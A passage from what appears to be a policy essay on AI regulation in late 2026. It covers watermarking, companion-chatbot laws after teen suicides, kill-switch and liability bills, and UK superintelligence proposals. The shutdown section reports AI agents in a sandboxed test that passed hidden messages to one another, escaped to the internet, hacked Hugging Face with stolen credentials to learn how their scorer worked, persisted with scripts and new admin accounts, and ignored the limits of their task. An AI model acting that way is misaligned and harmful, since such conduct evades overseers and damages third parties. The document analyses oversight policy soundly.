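These tests suggest that marks will often survive careless copying but seldom a competent attempt to remove them. Marks should help a newspaper that receives a synthetic photo from a well-meaning reader. They will do less against the election forgers and voice cloners whom Becker describes, who have a reason to remove the mark or use a generator that never adds one. California will address unmarked generators from January, when websites that host generators for download must not knowingly offer one that omits the required disclosures (Mayer Brown, 2025). Someone can still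 download a compliant generator and delete the part that adds the mark.

Neither law sets a figure for how much editing a mark must survive. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) argues that the EU's four criteria, "effective, interoperable, robust, and reliable", have no operational definition. Every watermark in the tests above might fail a strict reading of California's "extraordinarily difficult to remove", so compliance depends largely on what a court considers technically feasible.

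California also plans to mark genuine recordings. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must build in a way to record where a photo or video came from. Viewers will have some reason to doubt footage without such a record only if most real footage eventually carries one.

### Three approaches to companion chatbots

New York passed the first American law on companion chatbots in May 2025, as part of its state budget. California's followed that October. The table describes the GUARD Act, a federal bill by Hawley and Blumenthal, as they introduced it.

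| | New York | California SB 243 | GUARD Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling users it is AI | At the start and every three hours | If a reasonable person would be misled; always for known minors | At the start and every 30 minutes |
| Break reminders | None | Every three hours, for known minors | None |
| Self-harm | Protocol to detect it and refer users to crisis services | Protocol to prevent harmful content and refer users to crisis services | Crime to offer a chatbot knowing that it encourages suicide, or recklessly |
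| Age checks | None | None | Required for every user |
| Minors | No special rules | Limits on sexual content | No companion chatbots |
| Enforcement | Up to $15,000 a day | Users who suffer harm can sue | Fines of up to $100,000 |

New York's disclosure rule most clearly reflects the idea that AI harms people by passing for a person. It requires operators to tell every user that the companion isn't human, even users who already know. SB 243 requires disclosure to adults more selectively. Its protections for minors depend on the operator knowing the user's age, which gives operators some reason to avoid finding out.

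The GUARD Act removes that incentive by making everyone prove their age, which somewhat reduces adults' privacy. Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that age verification is one of the ineffective ideas legislators are carrying over from social media, and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Ambrose writes for a think tank that usually favours light regulation. The objection is reasonable, but a rule for minors without an age check mainly protects children who admit their age.

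### Bereaved parents and the order of events

Several families say that a chatbot contributed to a child's death. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking with a character on the companion service Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had confided in ChatGPT, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes a third family. Cynthia Montoya's daughter Juliana, of Thornton, Colorado, began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

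On 16 September 2025, Garcia and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Hawley chaired. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act six weeks later, and the testimony probably contributed to their decision.

The testimony came too late to explain the state laws, though. New York had already enacted its law, and Digital Policy Alert records that California's legislature received SB 243 on 30 January 2025 and passed it on 11 September, five days before the parents spoke in Washington. Garcia's lawsuit is a more plausible influence on the California bill, since she sued three months before it was introduced and campaigned for it in Sacramento. Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's lead author, presented it as a response to growing concern about chatbots, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

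The GUARD Act also suggests that a legislator can hold more than one idea of AI. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it in October, a month after their testing bill, which treats AI as something that might scheme against its operators and escape their control. The GUARD Act addresses their worry about machines that pose as friends. Both worries are reasonable, and the recent deaths probably explain the second bill's form.

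### The design rule that SB 243 lost

An earlier version of SB 243, from July 2025, went well beyond disclosure. According to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), it required operators to take reasonable steps against "engagement-maximizing strategies" that manipulate users emotionally. Operators also had to tell every user that the chatbot was artificial before the first exchange and again every three hours.

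By 4 September, legislators had removed the engagement rule and limited the disclosure duty to cases where a reasonable person would be misled, with extra duties for users known to be minors. Yet the California Legislature's analysis of the new version gives the bill the same purpose as before, to address "the emotional manipulation risks posed by companion chatbots". Because the stated danger hadn't changed, a new idea of AI is a poor explanation for the weaker safeguards. Industry pressure is a more likely explanation, though the two analyses don't establish it.

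Newsom made a similar choice a month later, when he signed SB 243 and, on the same day, vetoed AB 1064. The vetoed bill would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom feared the bill was so broad that it might amount to a ban on children's use of chatbots. A company can comply with a disclosure rule by adding a sentence to the screen, but AB 1064 would have required it to anticipate what its chatbot might do in untested conversations.

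### Whether it helps to tell people

Disclosure changes how people feel about a conversation. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants received supportive replies written by an AI. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them than when they knew an AI had. A label should therefore weaken a user's bond with a chatbot if the user would otherwise think it was human, which supports SB 243's test for adults.

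Disclosure has less bearing on people who already know they are talking to an AI. According to Kevin Roose's *Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?* (2024), in The New York Times, Sewell Setzer knew that the character wasn't a real person, and a notice above the chats said that everything characters said was made up. His case shows that a user can read an accurate disclosure for months and still become deeply attached, though one death can't show that notices never help.

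Fang and colleagues (2025) studied attachment in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voice modes, and to different kinds of conversation. Everyone knew they were using a chatbot. By the end, those who used it more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

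The researchers didn't control how long people used the chatbot, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Participants averaged only about five minutes a day, so a reminder that appears after three hours would have reached hardly any of them, even among the more dependent ones. The reminder suits a teenager who talks through the night better than one who returns 20 times a day for a few minutes.

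Reminders may also do harm. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026), in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*, argue that some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human, and that reminding an isolated person that their companion isn't real could deepen their distress. They draw on earlier research, not a trial of the reminders that New York and California require. The legislatures chose the three-hour interval without such a trial, though one would be fairly easy to run, since an operator could vary the wording and timing at random and measure users' mood and later use.

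Labels seem to do little to protect voters from persuasion either. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some were told that a human expert did, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone believed them. Each person read a short message on a fairly obscure issue, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes, so labels might matter more where people hold firm views.

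### From labels to behaviour

A label also can't change what a chatbot has learned to do. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. A notice that the user was talking to AI would have been accurate before and after the update.

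Some provisions do regulate how the system behaves. SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. For the protocol to work, the operator has to recognise signs of danger in a conversation and change the chatbot's response, which is harder than showing a crisis line's number. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, the kind that companion users have. From 1 July 2027, operators must report every year how often they referred users to crisis services. A high figure could mean that many users were in distress or that the operator was good at noticing distress, so the state will need more than the count to judge a protocol.

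Legislators have moved further in this direction in 2026. Washington's HB 2225, which the governor signed in March, keeps the disclosures but also restricts manipulative techniques with minors, such as having a chatbot act lonely or abandoned when a child tries to leave. A similar rule was dropped from SB 243. In Congress, Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes the SAFE KIDS Act, whose sponsor, Senator John Curtis of Utah, names "unhealthy emotional dependence" as a danger. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) covers a bill to stop chatbots from having romantic interactions with children.

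These proposals rest on a different idea of the harm. A child can become dependent on a chatbot without mistaking it for a person, and the proposals blame the way the company designed it to behave. They are harder to enforce than a disclosure rule because a regulator can quickly check whether a notice is on the screen, but would have to read many conversations to decide whether a chatbot is manipulative.

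How a law defines a companion chatbot may matter as much as the duties it imposes. Adam Raine was using ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general assistant, so a law limited to products sold as companions would not have covered it. SB 243's definition depends on whether a system can meet a user's social needs, and it could well include ChatGPT. McQue reports that technology companies, including Google, are helping to write state chatbot laws while seeking wording that would exempt some of their main products. By Ambrose's count, nearly 100 state bills had been introduced by August 2026, giving the companies many drafts to try to influence.

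The position in early December 2026 is as follows.

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| New York's companion law | In force since 5 November 2025 |
| SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026; first annual reports due 1 July 2027 |
| California AI Transparency Act | In force since 2 August 2026; platforms and hosts from 1 January 2027, cameras from 2028 |
| EU disclosure and deepfake labels | In force since 2 August 2026 |
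| EU marking of AI output | In force since 2 August 2026, and for older systems since 2 December |
| Washington's HB 2225 | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| GUARD Act | Bill |

The EU's grace period for older generators ended only this week (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), so there is little evidence yet of how well providers comply. In the US, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, the House has passed its own package of children's online safety bills, which several senators call "toothless", and a Senate committee advanced four rival proposals in August. The bills will lapse in early January unless the two chambers agree by then.

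## Shutdown powers for AI that acts by itself

Labels and reminders work only if a person reads them. They would have made no difference in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told the agents to do it, and OpenAI didn't find out until a week after the attack ended. That month, two members of Congress introduced a bill to ensure that companies can shut such systems down and that the government can order companies to do so.

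### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access, and OpenAI intended the agents to work separately. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them.

Some of the tasks were impossible, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898. Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store. METR, which investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents got onto the internet through the same store and found login credentials that Hugging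 Face users had left exposed. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face and took control of parts of its live systems between 11 and 13 July.

Many agents already had the right answers but had got them by cheating, and their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check for this. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating. Some agents noted that Hugging Face was outside their assigned task and carried on anyway.

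OpenAI had earlier chances to stop its agents. OpenAI's technical report describes an alert on 27 June, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents using the software store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test need not stop. On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had crashed the store, OpenAI took it offline, which also wiped the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, after another alert.

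### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The bill covers systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that run such a system, offer it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, would update both definitions each year and have to consider models' abilities as well as companies' costs.

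Within 90 days, the department would have to require each covered company to be able to:

- stop running the model;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use;
- shut the system down.

The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), also promises an ability to "throttle" systems. The bill includes slowing a model down only as one of the measures the department must consider requiring.

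The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The term covers interference with a lawful shutdown, a system hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. It also covers loss of control, which the bill defines as pursuit of a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended. Only the category for unintended conduct requires harm, so the Secretary could often act before anyone was hurt.

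An appeal wouldn't suspend the order, and a company that defied it would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. A company earning $20 billion a year from a model takes in about $55 million a day, so it might find paying the penalty cheaper than obeying. The Attorney General could also take the company to court, which may be the more serious threat.

The bill probably wouldn't have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, because its definition of an incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion is reasonable because a developer that provokes bad behaviour in a laboratory shouldn't have to report every instance. The department could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents left the "controlled environment" that red-teaming requires, but "other structured testing", which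 the bill doesn't define, might still cover them. A better exclusion would end as soon as an agent affected anyone outside the test.

Whether the bill would apply may also depend on which model was responsible. Lieu's office blamed GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, but OpenAI reports that an internal research model it never intended to release did most of the hacking. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) interprets the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to others.

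At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If that fails, he will be well placed to try again, because House Democrats have elected him caucus chair and will control the chamber from January.

### Where one switch is enough

Shutdown is simplest when the developer hosts the model, because the model then runs on servers that the developer owns or rents. The developer can refuse new requests, end sessions in progress, withdraw access keys and stop each running copy, and could do all of this with a single command.

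Even then, the developer has to know where all the copies are. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down everything running on the research model's family. They then found another, little-used version and shut it down on 29 July. The agents must also be unable to override a shutdown. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and an administrator can often cancel a shutdown command or restart what it stopped.

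A model is much harder to shut down once its developer publishes the weights, because anyone with suitable computers can then run it without contacting the developer. A government could order large cloud companies to stop hosting the model, which might remove many of the copies in commercial use but would not affect those on private or foreign machines.

Lieu said the bill as written doesn't affect open-source models, according to his office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). He called them "a difficult problem" because people can change them however they like. SB 1047's shutdown clause had the same limit. This gap will probably matter more soon, because OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to become about as capable as the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

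The same difficulty would arise if an agent stole its own weights by copying them to a rented server, because the developer's switch wouldn't stop the copy. The bill counts an agent's unauthorised access to its weights as loss of control, so the Secretary could issue an order, but the company might have no way to carry it out.

In other cases, the model runs on the developer's servers while the agent acts on other companies' machines. Cutting off the model prevents new decisions but doesn't undo what the agent has already installed or changed. On Hugging Face's servers, the agents installed a script that fetched new commands every five seconds. A script like that can keep running after the model stops, until someone deletes it or restarts the machine.

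OpenAI staff also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created on the company's own systems. Shutting down the first model wouldn't have prevented what happened on 19 July, when agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had stolen and left in the software store, and used it to regain administrator access.

A complete stop therefore depends on the owners of the other machines, who must change passwords, delete accounts and look for altered files. They can do this only if they know about the intrusion. The bill would require a company under an order to notify the system's operators and users, but it doesn't mention victims.

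### What it costs to stop a popular model

A US government action had already led to widely used models being taken offline. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards that Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions later that month.

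In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) complains that the government had no options between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world". The bill calls for the department to consider graduated measures. For example, if one customer's agents started breaking into other companies' systems, the developer could respond in several ways.

| Measure | Who loses service | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
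| Suspend the customer's account | One customer | The agents have access to other accounts |
| Slow the model down | Everyone, partly | A few commands are enough to do the damage |
| Disable one ability, such as running code | Customers who need that ability | The agents can do harm in another way |
| Return to an earlier version | Everyone gets an older model | The earlier version has the same flaw |
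| Stop the model | Everyone | A copy is running somewhere else |

The less disruptive measures work only if the developer can tell which agents are causing the trouble. Suspending a customer's account wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, because the agents were OpenAI's own.

The harm from stopping the model also depends on what customers use it for. A hospital that uses it to draft routine letters can probably wait a day, but a bank whose AI agents are halfway through moving payments to a new system may not be able to. The bill directs the department to consider disruption to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems. It doesn't require customers to have a backup, and it has no equivalent of the EU rule that a system must stop in a safe state.

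Lieu describes a shutdown as the bill's last resort, but the text requires only that an order be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. An alarmed Secretary could therefore order a shutdown without first trying lesser measures, and justify it afterward.

### Britain's data centres and a proposed ban

The first British proposal came in March 2026, when Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, put forward a new clause for the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* would allow regulations to give a minister "last-resort powers" in an AI emergency. The minister could order the shutdown of data centres or of the AI systems they use or deploy.

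This approach could reach a downloaded model running on rented servers in Britain, which the American bill can't do. It wouldn't reach a model running abroad, even one attacking a British hospital. Closing a data centre would also cut off every other service in the building, so the power over individual AI systems looks more useful, provided the operator can identify them.

ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says that more than ten MPs from several parties supported the clause, and still describes it as a proposal. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that the Commons debated new clauses to the bill on 16 June. By August, the bill was in committee in the House of Lords.

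Sobel went much further in September with the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) explains that private member's bills like this one lack government backing and usually have little chance of becoming law, but can draw attention to an issue.

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, evade or displace the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. The definition makes no comparison with human thought. Developing such a system intentionally or recklessly would be a crime, and individuals could be imprisoned for life. The draft would also ban work on automating AI research and require precautions against improving an AI's ability to hack, manipulate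 people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology without meaningful human direction.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | UK amendment | Sobel's bill (ControlAI's draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could order a stop | Secretary of Homeland Security | A minister, if regulations allow it | Home Secretary |
| What would justify it | An incident that has occurred | An AI security or operational emergency | A suspected breach of the law that adds to the risk of superintelligence, or a dangerous ability that is near |
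| What could stop | Models of the largest companies | Data centres and AI systems they use or deploy | Activities, systems, equipment or computing resources |
| Duties during training | None | None | Filter training data and avoid rewarding dangerous abilities |

ControlAI's draft would let the Home Secretary issue an emergency direction, for up to six months at a time, to a developer that had broken no rule. That is a wide power to base on a prediction, although the minister would have to state the evidence and consider less restrictive measures. The draft also has a practical weakness, because it lets the minister order a developer to stop a system but doesn't require companies to build and maintain the means of stopping it.

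### Where the proposals came from

The dates suggest that the Hugging Face attack did not prompt the American bill. The draft on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, but Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July. That draft already contained the shutdown duty, the emergency orders and the exclusion for testing. The attack probably helped the bill get attention. The exclusion is easier to understand if the drafters had never heard of the attack.

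The Anthropic episode in June is a more plausible explanation. It happened a month before the date on the draft, and the bill's graduated measures directly address what Lieu disliked about it. The episode would explain why the bill gives the department emergency powers, but not why it includes provisions on concealment and unintended goals, since the government objected that people could misuse Anthropic's models.

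Those provisions fit Lieu's idea of AI. He has a computer science degree and, about a year before the bill, had an AI agent pitch one of his articles to the Los Angeles Times. He gave it a new email account because he couldn't predict what it would do with his real one. His article on the bill contrasts an agent with his son, who would come home without milk if he didn't have enough money, rather than rob a bank. Lieu published the email story after the Hugging Face attack, so he may have chosen it to suit his argument. But setting up a separate account was a practical precaution, which suggests that he already expected agents to do things nobody had asked for.

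Legislators who see AI as an agent still propose different safeguards. Representative Brad Sherman's proposal, which his office describes in *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, concerns AI that might become a "creature" with its own objectives, and its title refers to research and threat assessment. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders' office describes an agency that would monitor frontier systems throughout their lives and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. Lieu also sees the danger as an agent, but he borrows his remedy from product law, comparing his bill with recalls of contaminated food, dangerous toys and unsafe cars.

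In Britain, advocates supplied much of the wording. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the group worked with Sobel on the amendment and drafted his bill with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. The amendment came before the PocketOS deletion in April and the incidents that summer, so those events cannot have prompted it. The bill followed the Hugging Face attack, but the campaign for a ban was already well under way.

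Sobel's beliefs may still explain why he agreed to sponsor both texts. He told The Telegraph that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike" in the harm it caused. He could have held this view before meeting ControlAI or adopted it from the group, which briefs members to persuade them of this danger. Either way, the detailed list of precursor abilities is better evidence of ControlAI's idea of AI than of Sobel's. ControlAI also endorsed the American bill, but that doesn't show the group helped write it.

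### What a switch leaves out

A shutdown mechanism has no effect until someone decides to use it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. The company could have stopped the test on 27 June, but its staff saw no need to. The Kill Switch Act would require a company to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, so a company that monitors its agents poorly would have more time to report than one that monitors them well.

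Supporters of the bill say it fills a different gap. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argues that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems when something goes wrong. This is a good reason to require a shutdown capability, but the requirement needs to be paired with monitoring. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

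Some harm will also be done before anyone can respond, as in the nine-second PocketOS deletion. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one part of the system to administrator-level control across several clusters in under 13 hours. The Secretary would have to consult two other officials before issuing an order. OpenAI concludes that safeguards must "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves".

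A slow switch can still limit the damage. After Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked OpenAI's own research systems until 19 July. Stopping them on the 13th would have prevented most of that second attack. Companies could also use the switch without waiting for an order, and software could suspend an agent automatically as soon as it tried something forbidden. The bill allows automatic suspension but doesn't require it.

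The American bill also deliberately sets no rules for how developers train their models. "We don't slow down how they build their models," Lieu told CNBC, comparing the bill to crash testing for cars. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", meaning that customers will trust agents more if someone can stop them. He is probably right about customers, and his argument may win votes from members who worry about innovation.

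But some of what went wrong at OpenAI began in training. OpenAI found that, during a training run, its research model had increasingly probed its test environment for hidden files and weaknesses, and that training had then reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised communication between agents also became more common during training. A shutdown doesn't remove those tendencies from the weights, so they will remain if the company switches the model back on. ControlAI's draft addresses this with its rule against rewarding dangerous abilities, though a developer would have to notice that it was rewarding them. Connor Leahy, who directs ControlAI's American work, called the Kill Switch Act "a great step in the right direction" and said that addressing the risk of extinction from superintelligence would take more work.

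## Liability bills that treat AI as a product

Lieu's bill is about stopping an agent, but Senator Josh Hawley is more concerned with who pays for the damage. On 30 September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, he chaired the Senate hearing on rogue AI agents. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said. He argued that an agent's makers should be responsible if they made it recklessly and it crashed a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that this position put him at odds with the White House and much of his own party. The day before the hearing, President Trump met AI executives, who signed safety commitments that he called "morally binding".

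Other senators talked more about China than about what agents are. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China wouldn't pause if America did, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, felt caught "between a rock and a hard place". Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China, which restricts the internet so tightly, would let rogue agents loose in its economy. These points don't fully answer Hawley, because a company that has to pay for damage can keep developing AI, though the expense may slow it down. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, wanted more than voluntary commitments. Blumenthal urged support for the testing bill he had written with Hawley.

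The witnesses were more specific about safeguards. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing group Apollo Research, proposed "embedded evaluations". LaCasse explains in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that independent researchers would get the same access as employees and test a model throughout its development. Hobbhahn also wanted developers to keep readable records of models' reasoning. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, recommended strict liability for cases where an AI agent kills or injures someone or damages critical infrastructure. The company would then have to pay for the harm even if it had taken care.

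Hawley called agents a product at a hearing whose title referred to "AI Agent Attacks". The two terms are compatible, since "agent" describes what the software did and "product" indicates who should pay. He already clearly favored lawsuits in May 2023, before he used the "product" label, so he seems to have chosen the remedy first.

### How a lawsuit can produce a safeguard

A liability law usually leaves the company to choose its own safeguards, on the theory that the company knows its product best and would rather prevent harm than pay for it. Senators at the hearing made this argument about incentives, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

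| Claim | What the victim usually has to show | What a developer might do in response |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | A practical, safer design existed | Require approval before deletions |
| Failure to warn | The company kept quiet about a risk it should have known of | Tell customers to keep the agent off live systems |
| Negligence | The company didn't take reasonable care | Test, monitor and act on alerts |
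| Strict liability | The product was defective, however careful the company was | Take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents |

For some activities, such as blasting with explosives, courts make the company pay even if nothing was defective. Warnings are the weakest of the four for AI agents, because the person harmed is often a stranger who never saw the manual.

Suppose, for example, that a vendor sells a coding agent to 1,000 firms, and each year the agent deletes other people's records at one customer in 500. If each of those two accidents costs the victims $400,000, the expected harm is $800,000 a year. Requiring a person to approve every deletion would cost $250,000 a year and prevent three-quarters of the harm. Testing the agent on a copy of each customer's systems would cost another $300,000 and halve the remaining harm.

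| Precautions | Yearly cost | Expected harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Approval step | $250,000 | $200,000 | $450,000 |
| Approval step and testing on copies | $550,000 | $100,000 | $650,000 |

In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. On that test, the vendor is negligent if it omits the approval step, which costs $250,000 and prevents $600,000 of harm, but not if it skips the extra testing, which costs $300,000 and prevents $100,000.

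A vendor facing negligence claims would therefore add the approval step and owe nothing for the remaining $200,000 of harm, which the victims would bear. Under the fullest form of strict liability, it would make the same choice, since $450,000 is the lowest total, but it would pay the $200,000 itself. Under that rule, it would also profit from inventing a cheaper test, even one that no court had heard of.

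This works only if victims can win their cases. If only one in four could, a vendor with no precautions would expect to pay $200,000 a year, less than the approval step costs, so it would leave the step out. Liu reports Kim's worry that many agent incidents may never become public, which could also weaken liability. Hobbhahn's proposal to keep reasoning records could help victims prove their cases, because METR used such records to work out why the agents attacked Hugging Face. But the records may become less useful. Hobbhahn told the senators that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in language that people couldn't fully understand.

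In real cases, nobody knows how often a given agent will delete a stranger's data, so a jury would judge the precaution largely by common sense and hindsight.

### The AI LEAD Act

Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act at the end of September 2025, a year before the hearing. It would classify AI systems as products and, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, create a federal right to bring product liability claims. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office, Hawley compares AI with a defective toy car, for which a parent can sue the maker.

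The bill has no compute threshold and no list of high-risk uses, so it could cover a small firm's chatbot as well as a frontier model. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. A deployer could be liable in the developer's place if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. The federal attorney general, state attorneys general and injured people could all sue, and developers couldn't use contracts to avoid the law.

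The product label matters legally because American courts haven't settled whether software is a product. In Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims to proceed in May 2025 if they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. With a federal statute that defines AI as a product, other families would not have to win the argument that an app is a product again in each state.

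Recent deaths probably explain the timing of the AI LEAD Act. Garcia and Matthew Raine had testified two weeks earlier, and *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable*, an endorsement from the advocacy group Center for Humane Technology, links the bill to parents' testimony that month. The deaths explain less about why the sponsors chose liability, because both had wanted people to be able to sue technology companies since at least 2023. Hawley introduced his testing bill the same week as the LEAD Act.

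*Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that Hawley's two bills would set back American AI and the economy. The complaint has some merit because the AI LEAD Act's central phrase, "failure to exercise reasonable care", is vague. Developers would learn what it meant only as juries decided cases, and start-ups can't afford many lawsuits. But the vagueness also lets the standard rise as safeguards improve, whereas a fixed list of tests could be updated only through new legislation.

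Congress hasn't passed the bill, which faces the same January deadline as the testing bill.

### A hacking law for agents

Hawley's newer bill, with the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy, is the AI Agent Accountability Act. Accounts differ on whether the senators have introduced it. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that they had, while LaCasse reported a day later that they had announced plans to. The senators' releases, which Targeted News Service carried, say they "announced" the legislation. According to the headline on Murphy's release, developers must put safety first "or Face Prison Time".

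The fullest account of the bill comes from Taiwan. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Operators would face civil and criminal liability for recklessness. Developers would face the same liability if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and they had no reasonable safeguards to prevent it. Both the U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

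The developer rule would suit the Hugging Face attack better than a product claim would. Product law usually covers goods that someone has supplied, and OpenAI hadn't sold the model that did most of the hacking. A company running a hacking test would also find it hard to deny knowing that its agents could hack. The parties would argue about whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable, given that staff had switched some off and let the test continue after an alert.

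The difficulty is that "should have known" is a normal standard for making a company pay damages, but criminal law usually reserves prison for people who knew what they were doing or consciously ignored a risk. An engineer who failed to foresee what a new model would do might deserve to be fired but not imprisoned.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has drafted a bill, the CLAIM Act, that deals only with lawsuits. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm from their agents, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Third parties need this help because American courts often refuse claims for purely financial loss from someone who has no contract with the company and has suffered no injury or property damage. If a car-rental firm lost a weekend's bookings when PocketOS's database disappeared, a court might not count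 the bookings as property and could refuse the claim.

### Europe's revised directive

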